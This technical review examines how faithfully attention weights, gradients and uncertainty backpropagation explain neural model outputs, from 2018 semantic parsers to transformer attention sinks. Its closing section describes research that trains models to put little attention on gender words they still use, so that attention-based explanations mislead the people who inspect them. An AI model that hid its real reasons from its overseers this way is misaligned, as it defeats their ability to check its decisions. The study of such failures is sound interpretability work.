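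If the noise was the percentage kind, each derivative is multiplied by the entry it belongs to:

$$\operatorname{Var} \approx \sigma^2 \sum_d \left(x_{k,d}\, \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{k,d}}\right)^2$$

This is similar to gradient times input, but squaring removes the signs. The approximation gives the same quantity, apart from a constant factor, for dropout on the word vector, because dropout also multiplies each entry by a random number. The similar results with dropout are therefore weak confirmation of the ranking, since the approximation predicts the same ranking for both if the original noise was also the percentage kind.

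It is unclear how good the approximation is, because the 2018 paper has no figures for the size of the word vectors after training. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a noise vector with 150 entries has a typical length of about 0.6, and one with 250 entries about 0.8. In Dong and Lapata's earlier parser, every parameter started at a random value between −0.08 and 0.08. If word vectors started that way in the 2018 parsers too, the noise was about as large as the vectors were before training changed their size.

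For larger noise, the variance still has a close link to gradients. With Gaussian noise of any size and a smooth function, two standard inequalities give

$$\sigma^2\, \lVert \mathbb{E}[\nabla p] \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \operatorname{Var}[p] \;\le\; \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla p \rVert_2^2\big]$$

where the averages run over the noisy versions of the word vector. The average gradient on the left is an existing attribution method, SmoothGrad. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) motivates it by the fact that a derivative may fluctuate sharply over short distances, which makes the gradient at a single point less meaningful than an average over its neighbourhood. If the gradient hardly changes within the range of the noise, both bounds equal the earlier approximation. If it changes a lot, the bounds move apart and the reference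 ranking may differ from that of the plain gradient.

The choice of noise can therefore favour one method over another. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) similarly proves that, in a different perturbation test, the explanation with the best possible score depends on the distribution of the perturbations and resembles a smoothed version of integrated gradients. In Dong and colleagues' test, additive noise favours methods that measure how sensitive the output is to a word vector. Percentage noise also takes the size of the vector's entries into account, as the shares in uncertainty backpropagation do. It is hard to tell how much the test favoured their own method without knowing which noise they used.

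### Influential words and uncertain words

The derivation also makes it possible to check the assumption that noise affects only genuinely uncertain words. The probability of the whole output is the product of the token probabilities $p_t$, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_k} p = p \sum_t \nabla_{x_k} \log p_t$$

The factor $p$ is the same for every word and has no effect on the ranking. For an output token with only one serious competitor, and with $z_t$ and $z'_t$ as the logits of the chosen token and the competitor,

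$$\nabla_{x_k} \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\, \nabla_{x_k}(z_t - z'_t)$$

The first factor partly supports the assumption. If the parser gives an output token a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and if it gives 0.5, the factor is 0.5. A word that influences only the 0.99 token needs fifty times as strong an effect on the logits to get the same reference score as a word that influences only the 0.5 token. Words connected to uncertain output tokens therefore tend to rank higher, as they should.

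However, the factor $1 - p_t$ is the same for all words that influence the same output token. Their reference scores therefore differ only by how strongly each word affects the difference between the two logits, and a word may have a strong effect because it removes uncertainty. In the earlier example, "the flight is at 9 in the morning", only "morning" favours 9 a.m. over 9 p.m. Suppose that noise in a word's vector changes that word's contribution proportionally. Noise in "9" then raises or lowers both logits by the same amount and leaves the choice between the readings unchanged. Noise in "morning" changes the probability of 9 a.m., so "morning" gets the higher reference score even though it removes the uncertainty.

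The noise test thus has much the same weakness as the methods it evaluates, because both give more weight to uncertain output tokens but then rank words by their influence on the prediction. A method could score well on this test without distinguishing the words that cause uncertainty from those that reduce it. The results are much better evidence that backpropagation identifies influential words than that it identifies the causes of uncertainty.

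### The missing gradient baseline

Given the derivation, the gradient norm of the output probability is the obvious method to compare, but Dong and colleagues didn't test it. If the noise was additive and small enough, the gradient norm should agree with the reference ranking almost perfectly. It might well have agreed better than uncertainty backpropagation did, without any special rules for gates and products. Because it calculates nearly the same quantity as the reference, that result wouldn't have made it a better explanation of uncertainty, but it would have shown how much of the agreement came from how the researchers built the test.

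Even an exact gradient ranking wouldn't reach an overlap of 1, because the reference scores themselves contain random error. A variance estimated from 30 roughly normal values has a standard error of about 26%, so two words with similar scores can easily swap places. Repeating the noise test and comparing the two rankings would show the highest overlap any method could be expected to reach. Dong and colleagues report no such figure, so it is unclear how far 0.79 is from that maximum.

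The thesis gives a likely reason for leaving out gradients. Dong writes that gradient methods assume a differentiable score, and that uncertainty scores don't meet this requirement. This is true of some of the measures he uses, such as the number of unknown words. Dropout variance can be differentiated, though, if the same random units stay off in each of the $F$ runs while the input changes. Its gradient is

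$$\nabla_{x_k} u_t = \frac{2}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} (\hat p_i - \bar p)\, \nabla_{x_k} \hat p_i$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the probabilities $\hat p_i$ over the runs. This takes 30 backward passes instead of one. Later researchers did build such methods: *Gradient Based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) introduces one called UA-Backprop, which has a confusingly similar name but is a different method.

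### Strength of the evidence

Dong and colleagues report significance tests for predicting whether an output is correct, but none for the overlap scores. For DJANGO, a rough calculation can replace them. The difference between two overlap scores on one sentence lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 1. If the comparison covered all 1,805 test sentences, the standard error of the average difference is at most 0.024. The gaps of 0.133 and 0.104 are both more than four times that, so the choice of test sentences probably doesn't explain them. The IFTTT gaps are smaller, and the paper doesn't give the number of test sentences left after removing non-English descriptions.

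Variation between trained parsers is a bigger concern. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce parsers that process a sentence differently. Yin and Neubig averaged their own results over three runs, whereas Dong and colleagues report a single set of overlap scores for each dataset. They also tested only LSTM parsers with one form of attention, so the size of the gap may not carry over to transformers.

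They also did not test whether the highlights help people check or reword a request. They could have compared how often users corrected a wrong program when shown attention highlights, backpropagation highlights or no highlights. They could also have removed the highlighted words and measured the parser's uncertainty again, which would at least distinguish words that raise it from words that lower it.

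Searches for the method's name found no independent replication and no later work that uses uncertainty backpropagation, although they could miss a study that describes it in other words. As late as 2022, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* called the explanation of predictive uncertainty "largely ignored". Repeating the original comparison should be fairly easy, because the donglixp repository contains a script for it and links to the data, the trained parsers and the precomputed scores, but rerunning that script would mainly check the published arithmetic. A more informative replication would train several new parsers, state the type of noise and include the gradient norm as a third method.

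## Mathematical analysis of what an attention weight leaves out

Dong and colleagues blamed attention's lower scores on inaccurate alignment. But an attention weight can misrepresent a word's influence even when the alignment is right, because it is only one factor in the computation between the word and the output. The other factors are easiest to see in a transformer. Each attention head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, after scaling and a softmax, gives the attention weight $r_{i,j}$. The output of the head at position $i$ is

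$$y_i = \sum_j r_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value after multiplication by one more learned matrix.

### Weights on short and long vectors

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a vector $f(x_1)$ of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2. The first adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.2. The second token's contribution is therefore more than twice as long, although its attention weight is one ninth as large.

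*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by $\lVert r_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of the vector that the head adds. The paper tested this measure on BERT, a transformer that processes a whole text at once, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes a separator token between paragraphs. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give this token a very large weight, although changing the weight hardly affects BERT's predictions. The vector lengths explain why, because the separator's weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. The largest weights therefore tended to fall on the shortest vectors, and the heads added little.

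For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, and the lengths within an average head had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean. The correction therefore matters most for special tokens and punctuation, but it also affects common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06), so BERT reduces the influence of common words in a way that the weights don't reflect.

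Uncertainty backpropagation with constant attention weights already accounts for some of this, because its shares also depend on how large the entries of the encoder states are.

Even the length of a token's contribution leaves out its direction. If one token adds the vector (3, 0) and another adds (−2.9, 0), both contributions are long, but their sum is only (0.1, 0).

### Mixtures of words in later layers

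The encoder states of the 2018 parser contained information about earlier words, and a transformer mixes information from different words again in every layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradient norms to estimate how much each input word contributes to each vector in BERT. The word at a vector's own position contributed a median of 31% after the first layer and 11% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors received a larger contribution from some other word than from their own. Although most of the content of the final vectors usually came from other words, a linear mapping could recover the original word from 93% of them.

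Attention rollout tries to trace the mixing with attention weights alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, first average the weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix $R_\ell$. They then account for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that each position keeps its old vector. Rollout assumes that the old vector and the attention output matter equally, and multiplies the resulting matrices:

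$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} R_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Consider two words and two layers, where row $i$ contains the weights used to update position $i$:

$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the residual connections, the product is

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

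If the model predicts from position 2, the last layer's attention weight on position 1 is 0.8. Rollout gives word 1 only 0.3, because position 2 keeps much of its own vector and position 1 already contains information about word 2.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. As a reference, they replaced each word with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The last layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this reference, and rollout had 0.71. On a pretrained sentiment model, with gradients as the reference, both correlations were weak, at 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

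Rollout ignores vector lengths, and the fixed weight of one half it gives the residual connection is a guess. A more serious problem for explaining uncertainty is that its scores don't depend on which output is being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, for image classifiers, rollout gives the same scores whichever class has the highest logit. It would also give the same scores whether the output being explained was a logit, a probability or an entropy.

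Language models that generate text add a further bias, because each position can use only itself and earlier positions. If three tokens each give equal weight to every position they can use, then after ten layers rollout assigns 90% of the third token's score to the first token, even though no layer gives it extra weight. The first token can use only itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of available positions before applying rollout to such models. *AtMan* (2023) reports that an adapted version of rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, against 73.7 for its own method.

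ALTI keeps rollout's multiplication of layers but replaces the attention weights. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, include the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it. They write the output at position $i$ as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each input position, plus constant terms. They then measure how close each vector is to the complete output:

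$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. ALTI uses it instead of ordinary length because transformer vectors have a few extremely large entries, which would dominate the result if squared. If the two contributions are (5, 0) and (−1, 1), the output is (4, 1), with a size of 5. The first contribution is 2 away from the output and the second is 5 away, so ALTI assigns them shares of 1 and 0. Shares based on ordinary length would be about 0.78 and 0.22.

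ALTI takes direction into account, but it can't show that the second token worked against the first. ALTI did better than gradient methods in tests that removed or kept the highest-scored words, on all three models and four datasets that Ferrando and colleagues tried. However, it stops at the final vector before the output layer, so like rollout it gives the same scores for every target.

### Different weights with the same output

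Even within a single head, the output may not determine the attention weights. Suppose three tokens have the scalar values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, but the middle token would seem to matter most under the first set and least under the second.

Brunner and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for long inputs. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$. If a row vector $\tilde r$ satisfies $\tilde r\, T = 0$, adding it to the weights changes nothing in the output:

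$$(r + \tilde r)\, T = r\, T$$

The rows of $T$ can't span more dimensions than a value has entries, $d_v$. With more than $d_v$ tokens, some rows must be combinations of others, so such vectors $\tilde r$ exist. The new weights must also add up to one, which adds one more linear constraint, so the proof needs at least $d_v + 2$ tokens. They must also stay non-negative, which they do if the change is small enough, because a softmax makes every weight positive. There may be no alternative weights if one token has practically all the weight.

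In BERT $d_v$ is 64, so the proof applies to inputs of 66 tokens or more. The 2018 parser's inputs were much shorter on average, so the proof hardly matters for that model unless its encoder states had very few entries. For a large language model with 128 entries per head, the proof applies to prompts of 130 tokens or more.

The theorem holds the values fixed and doesn't require that the head be able to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head usually can't produce arbitrary weights, because it computes its whole table of weights from queries and keys with a limited number of entries. This rules out many alternatives. They concluded that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but not always unique.

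Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which is what remains of the weights after removing the part that has no effect on the output. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which also gives an output of 2. In BERT's middle layers, this correction removes the large weights on the separator token, which agrees with the vector lengths. But effective attention can be negative and doesn't have to add up to one, so it can't be used directly to divide uncertainty among the tokens. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another projection that restores a probability distribution.

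### Signs and the layers after attention

Attention weights are never negative, and the model applies them before the layers that turn the weighted mixture of word vectors into a prediction. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out what the weights therefore leave out, using a transformer simple enough for exact formulas. It classifies a text as positive or negative with one attention layer and a linear output layer, and computes its prediction from a special classification token. It has no residual connections, and the softmax is its only nonlinear function.

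With a single head, the prediction is $f = \sum_t r_t\, (w \cdot v_t)$, where $v_t$ is the value of word $t$ and $w$ contains the weights of the output layer. A positive $f$ means a positive text. The gradient with respect to the word vector is

$$\nabla_{x_t} f = r_t \left[ W_v^{\top} w + \frac{w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^{\top} q \right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_s r_s v_s$$

where $q$ is the query of the classification token, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. With several heads, the gradient is the average over the heads.

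The first term in the brackets describes the effect on the prediction of changing the word's value while its attention weight stays fixed. The second describes the effect of changing the attention weight. More weight on a word raises the prediction only if its value favours a positive prediction more than the average value $\bar v$ does.

Since $r_t$ multiplies the whole expression, a word with an attention weight of zero also has a gradient of zero. Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains why attention weights and gradients correlate. They warn that the relation may not hold in deeper models, where a word can also affect the prediction through other positions.

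An attention weight leaves out the sign and size of $w \cdot v_t$, which also affect how much a word contributes to the prediction. Suppose two words have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and $w \cdot v_t$ is −1 for the first and 4 for the second. They contribute −0.7 and 1.2, so the prediction is 0.5, which is positive. Judged by attention weight, the first word is the main reason for the positive prediction, although it made the prediction less positive. A word for which $w \cdot v_t$ is 0 contributes nothing, however large its weight.

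The same paper derives a formula for LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts in which no word occurs twice, a word's LIME score in the one-head model is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\, w \cdot \big(r_t v_t - r_{h,t} v_{h,t}\big)$$

where $h$ marks the values for the placeholder that replaces a removed word. LIME uses only the model's predictions, yet its scores also combine the attention weight with the value and the output layer, and they keep the sign.

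These formulas show exactly what attention weights leave out in a one-layer model, but not how much they leave out in a large one. More layers add nonlinear functions and more mixing, whose effects could partly cancel or accumulate.

### Attention sinks

Many language models give a large part of their attention weight to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention weight across the layers of one model, and 83% in one layer. Dividing an output token's uncertainty among the input tokens in proportion to these average weights would assign nearly half of it to the first token.

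Removing the first token and rescaling the other weights doesn't fully solve this. Suppose one head gives 0.96 to the sink and 0.03 and 0.01 to two words, while another gives 0.04 to the sink and 0.24 and 0.72 to the same words. Rescaling each head before averaging gives both words a score of 0.5, while averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.27 and 0.73. The results differ because the first procedure counts a head that puts almost all its weight on the sink as much as one that puts almost all its weight on the words.

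The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to one even when no token contains anything useful, so the model learns to put the weight where it does little harm, as BERT does with the separator. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token can't attend to any other token, so attention never mixes information from other tokens into it.

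Papers from 2026 propose more detailed explanations, which don't entirely agree. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that averaging reduces variance. If position 10 averages ten independent values equally, the result has a tenth of their variance, while the first position keeps its full variance. According to their analysis, a few neurons then amplify this difference until the first token's vector is unlike all the others. They produced sinks at positions of their choice, either by changing which tokens a position could use or by increasing the variance there, which is good evidence that the difference in variance can cause a sink.

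*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) examines the extremely large values that often occur in a few entries of the sink's vector. In Llama 2 7B, an early layer adds these values and a late one removes them. Between those layers, normalisation divides the vector by its length, which brings the ordinary entries close to zero. For example, (1000, 2, −1) and (1000, 5, −1) become nearly identical. The sink therefore looks much the same in every text, which makes it easy for a head to match. But sinks remained when Sun and colleagues suppressed the large values with a different normalisation, so the amplification that Li and colleagues describe is probably not necessary for sinks. Sun and colleagues attribute sinks mainly to the number of dimensions in each head and the lengths of the texts used in training.

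It is also unclear whether the weight on a sink affects the output. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites both the view that the sink is a way to add nothing and a recent argument that it carries global information that shapes the output. If the second view is right, discarding the first token removes part of the explanation.

Qiu and colleagues removed most of the sink by changing the architecture. Their models multiply each entry of a head's output by a gate, as in an LSTM, so a head no longer needs a sink to add almost nothing. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In models with 15 billion parameters, the gate also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76, so a model doesn't need a strong sink to predict text well. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) traces the effect to training, where the gate weakens the gradients that pass through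 the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that newer models differ in both context length and architecture.

Another design adds a learned number $b$ to the softmax, which takes up weight without belonging to any token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as ordinary attention with a gate. If $s_t$ are the scores before the softmax, the new weights are

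$$\tilde r_t = r_t \cdot g, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If two tokens have $e^{s}$ equal to 3 and 1, adding $e^{b} = 4$ to the softmax denominator reduces their weights from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.375 and 0.125. The ranking within the head stays the same, but a head whose scores are low relative to $b$ now has smaller weights than other heads.

Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, place the gate after the attention weights. The weights no longer concentrate on the first token, but they leave out one more factor, the gate. A head can give a word a weight of 0.9, and the gate can then block almost everything the head receives from that word.

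### Gradients and small changes

A gradient covers the whole path from the target back to the word vectors, so it includes the values, the mixing in each layer, the gates and the output layer. It also keeps the sign of the effect, unless one takes its norm.

However, Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a plain gradient, like an attention weight, ignores the size of the input. In the sum $y_i = \sum_j r_{i,j} f(x_j)$ with constant weights, the derivative with respect to $f(x_j)$ is $r_{i,j}$. Multiplying the gradient by the input restores the missing factor.

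A more basic limit is that a gradient describes only small changes around one input. In the example with contributions of −0.7 and 1.2, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the first word's score before the softmax is 0.7 × (−1 − 0.5) = −1.05. At that rate, lowering the score by 1 would raise the prediction by 1.05, and the actual increase is 1.19. Lowering it by 5 would raise the prediction by 5.25, but the actual increase is only 3.42, because the attention weight can't fall below zero.

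The gradient can also be far too small. If the first word's attention weight were 0.99 instead of 0.7, the derivative would be about −0.05, yet removing the word would raise the prediction by 4.95. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change in that word's score barely changes the head's output, so the gradient leaves out most of the word's effect through its attention weight.

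A gradient describes the effect of small changes to a word's vector, but someone rewording an uncertain request can only add, remove or replace whole words. Changing "9 o'clock" to "9 a.m." is not a small change to a vector. Integrated gradients covers larger changes, but its scores depend on the choice of baseline and path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and recommend that researchers report them with the scores.

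## Agreement with gradients and experiments that replace the attention weights

The formulas show what an attention weight leaves out, but only experiments on trained models can show how much this matters. The best-known dispute about such experiments began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

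They trained models for seven two-way classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews (SST and IMDB), the topics of news articles, and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They added four question-answering tasks and SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads the text in both directions, so each encoder state $h_t$ contains information from both sides of word $t$. The prediction is

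$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t r_t h_t\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is an attention weight, $\theta$ contains the weights of the output layer and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. They also trained a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so that $h_t$ depends on word $t$ alone.

### Agreement with gradients and word removal

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other rankings. One used the absolute value of gradient times input. The other, leave-one-out, deleted each word in turn and measured how much the output changed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 therefore means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order. Where the table gives a range, it covers the different classes:

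| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simple encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDB | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| CNN questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| SNLI | 0.31–0.33 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.57–0.59 |

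With the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

The difference between the encoders suggests that the mixing of words is a large part of the problem, as it probably was in the 2018 parser. However, some of the agreement for the simple encoder is built into the comparison. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they computed the gradients, so for the simple encoder, gradient times input is proportional to $r_t\, \lvert \theta \cdot h_t \rvert$, apart from any bias. The attention weight is therefore a factor in the score they compared it with. Leave-one-out has no such factor, but its agreement with attention was also about 0.375 higher for the simple encoder than for the BiLSTM.

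Leave-one-out as they measured it gives little information about uncertainty, because it records how much the output changes but not in which direction. Deleting one word might move a probability from 0.7 to 0.9, and deleting another might move it from 0.7 to 0.5. Both words get a score of 0.2, but the first deletion lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.33 and the second raises it from 0.61 to 0.69.

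In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the correlation results convincing but questioned some of the datasets. When they retrained the BiLSTM with uniform attention weights, its F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They concluded that these datasets can't show whether attention explains predictions, because the models hardly need attention. On the diabetes data, by contrast, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

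This may help explain why 20 Newsgroups had the weakest correlations of the classification tasks. But AG News had typical correlations (0.36 to 0.42 with gradients), and the correlation was no higher than 0.42 on the diabetes data, where attention clearly helped. So unnecessary attention can't account for most of the disagreement.

### Different weights in a trained model

Jain and Wallace first tested whether the weights determine the prediction by shuffling them. They kept the encoder states of each text fixed, reassigned the weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even when one word had most of the weight. The main exception was texts that the model classified as showing diabetes, where shuffling often changed the prediction substantially. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in those texts are strong evidence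 for the diagnosis.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probability by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For two words, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.37. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

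That example also shows how much the result can depend on the model's confidence. The original probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of −4.6. The search accepts any probability up to 0.02, which allows every logit below about −3.9. With an original probability of 0.5, the logit would have to stay between −0.04 and 0.04. Alternative weights should therefore be harder to find when the model is uncertain, which is the case that matters for explaining uncertainty. Jain and Wallace's plots group the texts by predicted class and largest attention weight, not by confidence, so they don't show how large this effect was.

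Even an uncertain prediction leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the attention weights, though. As Wiegreffe and Pinter point out, an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and their weights only have to produce one suitable number. The identifiability theorem of Brunner and colleagues is stricter, because it requires the whole mixture to stay the same. Similar encoder states add to this freedom, and if all the states were identical, any weights would give the same prediction. Bastings and Filippova cite a study that found BiLSTM states to be very similar. After the study trained the states to be more diverse, changes to the attention weights reversed predictions more easily.

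### Adversaries trained as whole models

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the component that computes them. Jain and Wallace's search chose new weights separately for each text, and there may be no single model that can produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight BiLSTMs that differed only in their random starting parameters, to measure how much attention weights vary without an adversary.

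The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. On the diabetes data they varied a lot for patients without the diagnosis, probably because no particular word indicates the absence of diabetes. Finding very different weights for those patients is therefore weaker evidence against attention. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also reports highly unstable attention weights on some datasets, and singles out the diabetes data.

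For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while computing different attention weights. For each text, its training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(r_a \,\Vert\, r_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly training rewards different weights.

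With $\lambda = 0$, the attention weights of the two models had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. Higher values of $\lambda$ raised the divergence considerably with little loss of F1. On IMDB it reached 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model. On the diabetes data it reached 0.409 with no loss of F1, but at 0.646 the F1 fell to 0.690, slightly below the 0.706 of the model with uniform weights. On the anemia data, another diagnosis task, a divergence of 0.666 came with an F1 of 0.895, also slightly below the 0.899 of the model with uniform weights. So models can learn misleading attention weights, but on the diabetes and anemia data, the models with the most divergent weights did no better than those with uniform weights.

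The original claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but found that searching separately for each text had considerably exaggerated how easy it is. The result may also not extend beyond classification, because *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different weights for question answering or inference between sentences.

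A trained adversary also has different parameters from the model it imitates, and may reach the same predictions in another way. Each model's attention weights could therefore be a fair description of its own computation. The experiment shows that predictions alone don't determine the attention weights, but it can't show that either model's weights are unfaithful.

### Attention weights in a simpler model

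Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights contain information that another model can use. They built a simple model that processes each word separately and combines the results using a given set of weights. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should be no better for this purpose than uniform ones. The F1 scores were:

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
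| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were better than uniform weights on all four datasets, and better than those the simple model learned. The adversary's weights did badly except on the anemia data, where they were also closest to the original weights.

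These results are good evidence that ordinary training produces weights with useful information about the task, but weaker evidence that the BiLSTM's predictions depended on the words with high weights. The BiLSTM reads the whole text before it computes the weights, so the weights can contain information about its conclusion. If it always gave most of the weight to a full stop in positive reviews and to a comma in negative ones, the simple model could classify every review correctly from the punctuation, even though the weights identified none of the words behind the BiLSTM's decision. Nothing suggests that the BiLSTMs used such an extreme code, but a high score can't rule out a milder version.

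### What each side means by explanation

Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to identify the words responsible for the output, and they treated alternative weights that gave the same output as equally plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. They also noted that some researchers require only a plausible account of a decision, and for that purpose it doesn't matter if other accounts exist. But plausibility needs to be tested with people, which neither pair of researchers did. If an explanation must identify the words responsible, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights are a problem, provided that a model can produce them.

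Jain and Wallace also conceded that the component that computes attention might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, that several explanations might be valid at once, and that the required level of correlation is partly subjective.

The stricter definition is the relevant one for dividing uncertainty among words, because Dong and colleagues' attention method treats each word's weight as its share of the uncertainty. If very different weights would have led to the same output, those shares don't show how much of the uncertainty each word caused.

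### Hiding words that a model still uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give little attention to words they were known to need. In one task, a model had to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender even more informative. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

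$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} r_t\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of words to hide, such as "she" and "Mr.". The penalty is 0.69λ if these words have half of the attention weight and 0.01λ if they have 1%.

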